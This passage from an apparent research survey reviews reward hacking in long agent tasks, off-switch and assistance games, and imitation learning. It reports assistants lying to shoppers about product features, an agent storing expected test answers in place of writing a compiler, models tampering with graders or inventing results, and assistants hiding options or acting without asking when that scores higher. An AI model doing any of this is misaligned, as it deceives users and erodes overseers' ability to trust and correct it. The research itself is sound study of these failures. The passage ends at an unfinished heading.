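This restriction conflicts with a popular way to train agents on long tasks. When a run of 64 turns earns one reward at the end, a bad command on turn three lowers the score of dozens of good ones after it. Zhang counts 56 published methods for estimating how much each step contributed to the final reward. These methods make learning more efficient, but Farquhar and colleagues' argument implies that they also give agents a reason to set up exploits in advance.

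### Judging actions before their consequences

An evaluator who sees everything an assistant did can still misjudge it, because whether advice was good often depends on what happens after someone follows it. *RLHS* studies this with shopping assistants. Customers often rate the conversation before they have used the product, so an assistant can earn a high rating by making the product sound better than it is.

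In the experiments, a simulated customer chose among three products and had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. Only the assistant could see the products' features. The customer's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. For a suitable product, utility was the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger language model, played the customer and judged which of two conversations was better. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons.

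After training on immediate judgements, an assistant based on Llama-2-7B had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average true utility was −0.71. It had learned to say that products met the customer's requirement when they did not.

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation has a language model simulate the outcome of the customer's decision before the evaluator judges the conversation. This raised the true utility to 0.18. The simulation must not depend on what the assistant said, so that the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. It doesn't have to be very accurate. The true utility was still 0.12 when Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes instead of the larger model. But both figures are modest, since a customer who never buys anything scores 0.

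*RLHS* also reports an experiment with 200 people, who made simulated purchases with help from assistants based on Llama-3-8B. Participants rated their assistant twice, before and after learning whether the product met their requirement.

| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate judgements | Assistant trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
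| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants were almost equally popular at first, so immediate ratings could not have shown which one gave better advice. But the task was simple. Participants chose from a few fixed questions, read pre-generated answers, and made a single decision. The consequences of many real decisions unfold in stages and are much harder to simulate.

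How much of the future does an evaluator need to see? If rewards at each step lie within a range of width $w$, then everything that happens more than $N$ steps later can change the difference between two returns by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}w}{1-\gamma}.$$

The insulin controller has a discount factor of 0.99 and takes five-minute steps, so an evaluator who sees four hours of glucose readings after a dose could miss up to 61% of the largest possible difference. An evaluator who sees a full day would miss less than 6%. These are worst cases, and they assume the evaluator discounts later harm as much as the controller does.

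The two remedies seem to contradict each other, since *RLHS* shows evaluators the outcomes that MONA keeps from them. Farquhar and colleagues argue that hindsight helps with single-step exploits, such as flattery, but risks creating multi-step ones. Both results make sense if what matters is whether the agent can affect how people measure the outcome. A shopping assistant cannot change a television's resolution, so checking the resolution exposes a false claim about it. In the loan task, the agent's summary influenced the decision that determined its reward. An agent that writes the tests for its own code can similarly influence its reward, so showing an evaluator the test results would not expose weak tests.

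### Visible and hidden tests in long coding tasks

Nobody can read all the code that an agent produces on a large project, so developers often rely on automated tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how misleading these can be. They set 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Agents could see a written specification and tests of individual features. A hidden set of tests then combined the same features, as real users would. The measure of reward hacking is the gap

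$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}},$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests passed.

Almost all agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The 90th-percentile gap, which nine in ten runs stay below, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on programs over 25,000. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

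The tests may explain part of this trend, because the long tasks had about nine times as much code as the short ones but almost the same number of visible tests (an average of 54, against 53). When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, rose by 25 points on a C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks.

Most of the gap also doesn't look like deliberate cheating. The most common failure was a program whose parts worked separately but not together. One database handled each type of query correctly in isolation, so it passed all the visible tests, but it passed only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, though they say it wasn't deliberate. An honest programmer who lacked the skill or time could have produced the same result.

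Deliberate exploits were rare but could be extreme. One agent, asked to write a compiler, instead wrote a program that stored the expected answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software that managed the agent's attempts kept the fake because it scored higher on the visible tests. This was partly a failure of selection, because the software would favour such a program even if the agent produced it only once.

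A gap between visible and hidden test scores can arise without any attempt to pass the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues ran SpecBench on a 186,000-line compiler that Anthropic's Claude had written under human supervision and that had been developed with a different set of tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which its developers' tests had not checked for. A small gap can also mislead, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

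An earlier study by the same team kept the tasks the same and varied how long the agents optimised. The agents tried to speed up 43 kernels, which are small pieces of code for graphics chips. They could measure each kernel's speed in isolation, while the researchers measured whether it sped up the training of a whole model. Between steps 10 and 100, the gap between the success rates on these two measures grew from 26.4 to 57.8 percentage points. Harder tasks can't explain this growth, so longer optimisation made the agents' measure less reliable. However, some of the kernels that were faster only in isolation may have been honest attempts rather than reward hacks.

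### Steps that agents cannot check

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) looked for shortcuts in the logs of 13 models that worked with files and code. Automatic rules flagged actions such as reading the grader's files, changing the evaluation or inventing the result of a skipped step. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and agreed with the rules on 94% of them. The models took shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases.

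Thaman also linked the steps into chains, with each step using the results of the one before. Shortcuts were uncommon in chains of one or two steps and somewhat more common in chains of up to four. Their frequency rose sharply at five steps, then levelled off. In all four families of tasks, agents can check their own work on the first four steps, but the grader checks the fifth against data or limits they cannot test. Thaman concludes that agents take more shortcuts when they cannot verify their work. If so, agents may take fewer shortcuts on a long task they can check throughout than on a short one they cannot check.

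The evidence for the jump is thin. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so a single shortcut changed its rate by 20 percentage points. The average rate at length five was 8.1%, or about five of the 65 chains. Chains of small, simple tasks showed a similar trend at lower rates, with 2.3% at length five. Those tasks don't lead up to the same hidden evaluation, so the inability to check may not fully explain the trend.

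Harder tasks had a clearer effect. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks with more data, tighter limits and additional hidden checks, but kept the same opportunities for shortcuts. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the original versions. All 13 models took more shortcuts on the harder versions. The table shows some of the models, in order of success.

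| Model | Success rate | Shortcuts on standard tasks | Shortcuts on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

The harder versions were also longer, so they don't separate the effect of difficulty from that of length. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) provides some evidence that separates the two. The researchers planted shortcuts in text-based games so that software could detect every use of them. Across most of the games and the five models tested, models took the shortcuts more often as the games became harder. The researchers made Wordle, in which players guess a hidden word, harder by allowing fewer guesses, which also makes the game shorter. Difficulty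 can therefore encourage reward hacking without adding steps.

Longer tasks give agents more time to discover an exploit. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games. The models often played several games before they first took the shortcut, then took it in nearly every later game. If an agent had a 10% chance of discovering an exploit in each game, it would have a 65% chance of finding it within ten. A short test could easily miss a habit that an agent develops later in a long run. Two other models never used the shortcut in this set-up.

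### Exploits that earned nothing

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the longest tasks, 20 software projects that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Agents had time limits of two to ten hours, and the average run used 27.2 million tokens. Across 1,300 runs, 13.8% included an attempted exploit, and in 10.2% the agent submitted work that contained one. None of these submissions earned any reward.

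Before releasing the tasks, Desai and colleagues used an agent to search for ways to cheat and fixed the weaknesses it found. During the runs, they restricted network access and checked for signs of tampering. Thaman found that limiting access to files and tightening the checks reduced shortcuts from 6.5% to 0.8% of cases, with no significant loss of success on the tasks.

The count of zero successful exploits may be too low. A language model identified exploits from the transcripts and test results, so an exploit that left no trace in either would have looked like an ordinary success. Desai and colleagues therefore call their rates lower bounds. They also did not give the same agents shorter versions of the projects, so the results don't show that length increased the number of attempts.

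The agents did become less competent during long runs. One agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. With the Claude Code software, the success rate fell from 41.9% to 3.2% as the longest stretch of repeated calls grew. In a separate analysis of 526 failures, the researchers attributed 15.4% to reward hacking and 73% to faulty code or running out of time. In long tasks like these, a low score on hidden tests is weak evidence of cheating unless the transcript shows an attempt to cheat.

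### Do more capable agents exploit rewards more?

Pan and colleagues found in 2022 that more capable agents often exploited flawed rewards more, but in SpecBench the gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests was larger for weaker models. The simplest explanation for the difference is that SpecBench's gap also measures competence, so models that program better would have smaller gaps even if all models were equally likely to cheat. Weaker and stronger models passed similar shares of the visible tests, but the weaker ones passed fewer hidden tests and produced more programs whose parts did not work together.

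The tasks also differ in whether honest work can earn the highest reward. Each SpecBench task has a reference program that passes every visible and hidden test, so an agent skilled enough to write such a program can earn full marks without cheating. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, stopping cars on the ramp earned a higher proxy reward than letting them merge, and greater ability helped the agent find that strategy. The loan task is similar, because an agent can get the top score only by using nationality. More capable agents should therefore do better on tasks where honest work can earn full marks and exploit the reward more on the others.

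In some tasks between these cases, honest work could earn full marks but is too difficult for the agent. A more capable model can do more of these tasks honestly, which would reduce exploitation on any fixed set of tasks. But developers tend to give better models harder work, and Thaman and Roth et al. both found that exploitation increases with difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on Thaman's standard tasks but took a few on the harder ones.

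Training seems to affect how often a model takes shortcuts more than general ability does. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, and it took shortcuts in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for V3. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had nearly the same success rate but very different shortcut rates. In Roth and colleagues' results for 12 models, the correlation between a model's overall exploitation rate and how often it won honestly is only about 0.3, and it almost disappears when one weak model is excluded.

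Desai and colleagues found that even frontier models differed widely on the same long projects. GPT-5.5 submitted exploits in 26% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. The software around the model also made a difference. Reward hacking accounted for 24% of GPT-5.5's failures in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, and 57% in Terminus 2, an open-source alternative.

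## Will an assistant still defer when it and its overseer know different things?

Human oversight is supposed to catch what training got wrong, but a person can stop an agent only if the agent lets them. Most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't achieve them once it is off. An assistant that wants whatever the person wants, but is unsure what that is, has a reason to let the person decide whether to shut it down. That reason can disappear when the assistant knows things the person doesn't.

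### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models the problem as a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's goal is to maximise the person's utility, but only the person knows $U$.

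A rational person allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is therefore

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)\ \ge\ 0.$$

For example, suppose the robot thinks the action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 7 on average, while waiting is worth 9, because the person will stop the action in the bad case. A robot that was certain the action was good would gain nothing by waiting.

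The robot's incentive to wait also depends on the person's judgement. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth $9(1-e)-2e$, which falls below 7 when $e$ exceeds about 18%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) explore other models of error-prone people. The robot would also stop asking if each request used up more than the 2 points it gains by asking.

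Designers could make the robot wait more often by making it less certain about $U$ than the evidence warrants. But in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this made the robot less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

The main result assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. This assumption fits poorly when a coding agent has read forty files that its user has not.

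### The file-deletion game

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistance game, in which a person and an AI assistant share a reward function that the assistant does not fully know. Each receives a private, limited observation of the state before the assistant decides whether to act, wait or switch off. The paper looks for the optimal policy pair, the two decision rules that together earn the highest average payoff.

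In the main example, a person wants to delete some files. Their operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only they know which. The assistant has code for the job that is equally likely to be legacy or modern, and only the assistant knows which. The table shows the payoff from running the code. Not running it has a payoff of 0.

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
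|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. A person with version 1.0 will refuse, because running unknown code is worth $(3-5)/2=-1$ on average. A person with version 2.0 will agree, because running it is worth $(-1+5)/2=2$ on average. The average payoff is 1.

Suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The person gives the same answers as before. But legacy code now runs on version 1.0 as well, which adds 3 points in a quarter of cases and raises the average to 7/4, the highest the pair can achieve. The person would have blocked that code only because it might have been modern, and the assistant knew it wasn't.

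Always waiting is still optimal when the assistant's observation is redundant, meaning it adds no information about the state to the person's observation. The original off-switch game is a special case. If the person's observation is redundant instead, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant never waits. In both cases, the party with more information can make the decision, even if it doesn't know the full state. Neither case applies to the insulin controller, because the patient knows about lunch and the controller has the exact record of recent doses.

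### When better information reduces deference

Garber and colleagues show that an assistant may defer less as the person learns more, contrary to what these two cases suggest. In a second version of the game, the operating system is equally likely to be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B.

| Operating system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
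| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

In this example, giving the person better information raises the average payoff but halves how often the assistant defers. If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, they do best to refuse on 1.x and agree on 2.0. The assistant then does best by always waiting, and the average payoff is 1. If the person sees the full number, they can refuse on 1.0 and agree on 1.1, where type B code works well. Always waiting would then earn 7/6, but the assistant can earn 4/3 by running type A code without asking, because this gains the point that would be lost when the person refused on 1.0.

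Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less. In another example, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. If it can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it asks permission unless there are many. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few, because it has to treat the other two cases the same way, and acting without permission in both is better on average than asking in both.

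Limited communication has a similar effect. An assistant that can send enough different messages to report everything it observes can always defer without loss. With fewer messages, an optimal plan may be to use them to explain rare situations and to act without deferring in the common one. Garber and colleagues show that adding a single message can make an assistant that always deferred almost never do so.

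Extra information or communication never lowers the best average payoff for a rational pair. It lets them choose better when to run the code, which can mean that the assistant asks the person more often or less often. But if the person ignores what the assistant's decision to ask implies, giving the person more information can lower the payoff. An assistant acting in the person's interests could then have a reason to withhold information.

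### Hiding information for the person's benefit

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) studied when an assistant interferes with what a person observes. An action interferes if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but given the person a more informative view. One view is more informative than another if someone could recreate the second from the first, for example by deleting details, but not the reverse.

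In one example, a person asks for a list of the available CUDA versions and installs one. Only the assistant knows which versions will work with the other software. It can't send a message, but it can remove versions from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones, so that whatever the person picks will work.

On its own, removing entries from the list gives the person less information. But a person who knows the assistant's policy can infer from the shortened list which versions are compatible, which the full list would not have shown. Emmons and colleagues therefore distinguish interference by single actions from interference by a whole policy. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere, although some of its actions may have to.

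That theorem requires the person, as well as the assistant, to play optimally, which may mean signaling preferences through an unnatural code. Suppose a person is choosing between two computers on a shared cluster, both built for ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose for the person between a machine like these and one with graphics chips. It can learn which they prefer by making one of the two computers look as though it has graphics chips. The person could reveal this preference without the trick, for example by picking the first computer if they like graphics chips and the second if they don't, but nobody would do this without prior agreement.

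Many people would call this trick deception. Emmons and colleagues prefer "interference" because a person who knew the assistant's policy would be less certain about the world but not misled on average. Real users seldom know an assistant's policy that well.

A third incentive comes from human error. A command has two options, one worthless and the other worth either 1 or 7. The full manual shows which option is better and by how much, while a summary shows only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume a Boltzmann-rational person, who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. With $\beta=1$, the person earns 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The summary helps because the person can't tell when little is at stake, and so takes more care in those cases. Emmons and colleagues describe the manual as harder to understand, but their calculation doesn't include its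 length.

| Why the assistant might interfere | When it has no need to |
|---|---|
| To convey what it knows | It has no private information, or it can freely send all of it to the person |
| To learn what the person prefers | The person plays optimally, or both can freely send each other everything they know |
| To reduce the person's mistakes | Neither condition helps, since this can happen even when nobody has private information |

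Free communication is a demanding condition, because reading messages takes time and people may misunderstand them.

An assistant with the right goals also has reasons to reveal information. In another CUDA example, the installation succeeds half the time, and the person then decides whether to run an experiment worth 1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the person's best choice is not to run the experiment. The assistant therefore turns logging on, which raises the average payoff from 0 to 0.5. Reward models trained on partial views can instead give higher scores for hiding such errors, a behaviour Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation.

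In a simulation, Emmons and colleagues had an assistant hide some of five products from a simulated shopper. Each product had one feature that only the shopper could see and one that the assistant might see. When the assistant saw none of its features, hiding products lowered the payoff. As it saw more of them, it became worth hiding more products. When the shopper chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five, which left the shopper no choice. An auditor who finds an assistant hiding options therefore can't conclude from this alone that its goals are bad. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants disclose when they filter information and let users turn the filter off.

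### Requests that the person ignores

In the file-deletion game, the assistant gets the best joint outcome by not asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a case where not asking leads to avoidable harm. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. Grabbing it is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if the shelf is about to collapse. The robot knows from its sensors whether the shelf is sound, but the operator knows only that 30% of such proposals are hazardous. Asking reduces the payoff by 100.

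The operator expects the grab to be worth $0.7\times430-0.3\times840=49$, so the operator would approve it. If the operator doesn't treat a request as a sign of danger, asking lowers the payoff by 100 without changing the operator's decision. The robot therefore goes ahead without asking, even when it knows the shelf will collapse. If both understood that the robot asks only when there is a hazard, the operator would stop the grab whenever the robot asked. Asking would then be worthwhile if the robot thought there was more than a 12% chance that the operator would mind the damage.

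Repeated interaction can solve the problem, but only after at least one hazardous grab goes ahead. The operator may learn from accidents, since 90% of hazardous grabs drop something and safe ones never do. Or the robot can ask even though the operator will approve the grab this time, so that the operator takes the next request seriously. The problem arises partly because the robot in this model can't cancel its own proposal, unlike the assistant in Garber and colleagues' game.

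### Why designers may still want deference

In Garber and colleagues' game, the assistant and the person share the same goals and make one decision, feedback doesn't reduce their payoff, and the person is rational. So if the assistant acts alone under the optimal pair of policies, that is best for the person. Garber and colleagues argue that shutdown incentives still matter because a payoff function may not capture everything a person wants.

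Designers may also be unsure whether the assistant has the right goals at all. Suppose there is a probability $m$ that the assistant in the first file-deletion game simply runs all code without asking. This would earn 0.5 on average. A designer who can force every assistant to wait is sure of 1 point, so it is better to let the assistant decide when to ask only if

$$1.75(1-m)+0.5m>1,$$

which holds when $m$ is below 60%. If running modern code on version 1.0 cost 50 points instead of 5, the bad assistant would average −10.75, and the limit on $m$ would fall to 6%. Always waiting would still earn 1. The case for requiring deference therefore depends mainly on how much damage a bad assistant could do.

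*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes building deference into the assistant's objective. The objective is a weighted sum of five scores: for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weight on waiting is so large that no task reward could make up for acting without approval. Nayebi proves that, in a single-decision game, an assistant with this objective will always wait, whatever it and the person can each see and however error-prone the person is.

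In the file-deletion game, this assistant would earn only 1 point if it couldn't communicate, but Nayebi lets it send messages. If it truthfully reports the type of code, the person can make the right choice every time, and the average payoff rises to 2, more than the assistant could earn by acting alone. So deferring may not lower the payoff when the assistant can explain what it knows.

But waiting doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Nayebi proves that an assistant can be fully correctable and still do harm on average, for example if the person approves things they shouldn't. The truthfulness score penalises only false statements, so an assistant with a badly chosen task reward could also mislead the person by leaving things out.

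Nayebi extends the theorem to many steps, but only under very restrictive conditions. The safety margins must be larger than anything the assistant could gain later, and the required weights exist only if the discount factor is below 1/11, which means the next step counts less than an eleventh as much as the current one. Fox and colleagues' insulin controller, by comparison, used a discount factor of 0.99. Nayebi suggests ways to measure the five scores in language models but reports no experiments.

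### Repeated decisions and imperfectly shared goals

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) takes a different approach to long tasks. At each step, the assistant chooses to act or ask, and at the same time the person chooses to trust the assistant or check. The person can change the action only if the assistant asks and the person checks. The paper gives conditions under which the person is no worse off whenever the assistant benefits from acting alone more often. The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give both the same reward, which makes the result true by definition.

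They also consider rewards that differ. If each party's reward is within $\kappa$ of a shared reward at every step, a switch from asking to acting that benefits the assistant can cost the person at most

$$\frac{4\kappa}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, this is $400\kappa$, so disagreements that are negligible at each step can add up to a serious conflict over a long task.

In a gridworld with lava that was absent when the agent was trained, the two players learned to ask and check near danger. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, even though the simulated human overseer knew only which moves were immediately safe and picked one of them at random. Overman and Bayati then trained two 30-billion-parameter language models, one as the assistant and one as the overseer, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The assistant asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of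 safe ones, while the overseer checked at 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

The designers labelled the risky steps in advance and built the penalties into the shared reward, so both models had clear feedback about when to check. Both could also see the full state of the game. The experiment shows that two models can learn when oversight is worthwhile, but it doesn't test whether a person could oversee an assistant that knows more than they do.

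## Can an overseer keep an agent safe by demonstrating, correcting or answering questions?

An agent that defers to an overseer is only as safe as the overseer's guidance. The overseer can demonstrate the task, answer the agent's questions or step in when something is going wrong, but will never cover every situation the agent meets. How much damage results from these gaps in guidance depends mainly on how long the task is, whether the actions are continuous, and whether anyone can undo a mistake.

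### Learning from demonstrations

In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, developers record what an expert does in each state and train a policy to predict it. This can fail because the policy's own actions determine which states it reaches next, and the expert may never have demonstrated what to do in them. For example, a driver who keeps to the middle of the road never shows how to get back from the edge. A policy that drifts towards the edge has no example to follow, so it is likely to make a bigger mistake and end up somewhere even less familiar.

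Suppose that a policy picks the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states the expert visits, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from the classical bound for a run of $H$ steps:

$$\text{extra cost}\ \le\ H^2\varepsilon.$$

The policy has $H$ chances to make its first mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to $H$ steps. With an error rate of 0.001 per step, it has about a 10% chance of making a mistake within 100 steps. That mistake could spoil up to 100 steps, so the bound on the expected number of spoiled steps is 10.

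Ross and Bagnell's remedy, with Gordon, is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner acts, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken. Developers add these labels to the earlier data, retrain the policy and repeat. The bound becomes

$$\text{extra cost}\ \le\ uH\varepsilon+\text{a constant},$$

where $\varepsilon$ now refers to the states that the learner visits. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the task is. With $u=1$, the same error rate adds only 0.1, apart from the constant. But if one wrong action can ruin the whole run, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the bound is no better than before.

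Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A person supplied the correct steering for each image. Training on more of the person's own laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each, or about 15,000 labels. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so a policy cloned from it got stuck when it came right up against one. DAgger's policies met this situation in training and learned to escape.

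The benefit was smaller in handwriting recognition, where DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. In this task, the policy's previous prediction is only a small part of its next input, so a mistake changes that input very little.

### Discrete actions and the choice of loss

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain imitation can do much better than the quadratic bound with a suitable loss function. They used the logarithmic loss, standard for language models, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the expert's action. Added up over a run, this loss measures how likely the policy is to reproduce the whole run. A policy that reproduces the expert's entire run 99% of the time can lose at most 1% of the range of possible total reward, regardless of the run's length.

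For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, their bound is

$$\text{reward lost}\ \lesssim\ \frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where $R$ is the range of the total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and the symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out constants. The horizon does not appear. If every step can earn up to one point, then $R=H$ and the loss grows linearly.

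The bound assumes that one of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. If developers train a separate policy for each step, quadratic growth returns. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, having the expert label the states the learner visits, as in DAgger, cannot improve on the bound. They still expect such labels to help in practice, for reasons that existing theory is too coarse to capture.

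### Why continuous actions can be much harder

A policy that outputs real numbers may learn every insulin dose to within a hundredth of a unit and still never match one exactly. The argument above relies on exact matches, so it gives no useful guarantee for such a policy. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the difficulty is real and not just a gap in the analysis.

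Smooth, deterministic imitators can fail even in stable systems, where the effects of any disturbance fade exponentially, both under the expert's control and with no control at all. For any learning method that produces these imitators, there is such a system where the error grows like $1.05^H$, up to a limit that depends on how smooth the policy is. If the system is stable only under the expert's control, the error can grow like $2^H$.

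The table shows what different rates of growth do to an initial error of 0.001.

| Growth | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Quadratic | 10 | 40 |
| 5% a step | 0.13 | 17 |
| 10% a step | 14 | 190,000 |
| Doubling every step | Passes 1 at step 10 | – |

The initial error is the chance of a wrong action in the first two rows and the size of an error in the others, so only the growth is comparable. Real losses also stop rising once a run has failed completely. At 5% a step, exponential growth is hardly worse than linear growth over 100 steps, and it overtakes quadratic growth only after about 220 steps. Exponential growth could therefore look harmless in a short test.

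The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. The expert's runs stay in one direction, so they don't reveal how the expert would respond to a deviation $d$ in another. Suppose the learner copies the demonstrated behaviour and responds to a deviation with strength $a$. For one choice of numbers in the construction, the next deviation $d'$ is

$$\text{System 1: } d'=(1.5+a)\,d,\qquad\text{System 2: } d'=(-0.875+a)\,d.$$

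A deviation shrinks only if the number in brackets is between −1 and 1. This requires $a$ to be between −2.5 and −0.5 in system 1 and between −0.125 and 1.875 in system 2, so no value works for both. The best compromise, about −0.31, makes deviations grow by 19% a step in either system.

Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but then the learner would not be imitating the expert. The result depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics, because a learner that knew which system it was in could choose a suitable $a$. The result holds for any method of learning from the demonstrations.

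In simulations of a system built this way, a cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training, but the policy performed worse when it was run. A developer who checked only that error would have seen steady improvement. Random control signals eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system settles down unless something keeps pushing it the wrong way.

This is a worst case. Foster and colleagues also trained policies on a simulated walking robot with continuous actions and found that the reward lost did not grow with the horizon.

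### Ways around the exponential growth

The theorem for stable systems covers only smooth policies that respond to the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. It does not cover two popular methods in robotics. Diffusion policies generate actions by gradually removing noise, and their randomness can differ from state to state. Action chunking has a policy choose several actions at once and carry them out without checking the state in between. Both did better than ordinary cloning in Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations, and chunking avoided exponential growth in error.

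Widely spread demonstrations also help. If the expert's states cover the surrounding area smoothly enough, the bound on ordinary cloning's error grows only linearly with the horizon, even if the system is unstable without control. Without this spread, no method that learns only from the expert's ordinary runs can rule out exponential error growth in an unstable system, even if it uses memory and randomness.

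*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves guarantees for these exceptions. In a system that is stable without control, long enough chunks of actions keep the total error within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, regardless of the horizon. The policy must carry out the whole chunk before recalculating, so predicting ten actions and recalculating after the first does not provide the guarantee.

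For unstable systems with smooth dynamics, Zhang and colleagues add noise to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations. They record the action the expert intended, so the data include examples of how to recover from small disturbances. The demonstrations are collected once, before training, and the expert never has to watch the learner. The impossibility result does not apply because the method changes the demonstrations. On two simulated robots, it performed about as well as repeated labelling or better. With a real car or patient, someone would have to decide how much disturbance was safe.

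Chunking may also succeed in practice for other reasons. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares it with policies that choose a new action at every step from an old observation. The delay was either fixed or chosen at random each time. The table gives success rates on simulated robot tasks.

| Tasks | Current observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
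|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

The delayed policies decided at every step, so making fewer decisions cannot explain these results. Lazzati and colleagues argue that an older observation comes from before the latest errors built up, so it is closer to what the demonstrator saw. Delay also helps a policy copy human pauses. In one task, people paused after reaching a drawer handle, but a policy that sees only the current image can't tell how long it has been waiting. Using a range of delays helps further, much as averaging several models does.

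These methods make oversight harder. A robot that carries out a chunk of ten actions will not react to anything new until it finishes, and a delayed policy also reacts late. The robot therefore needs a stop control that works independently of the policy, in case a person reaches into its path.

### Asking for help

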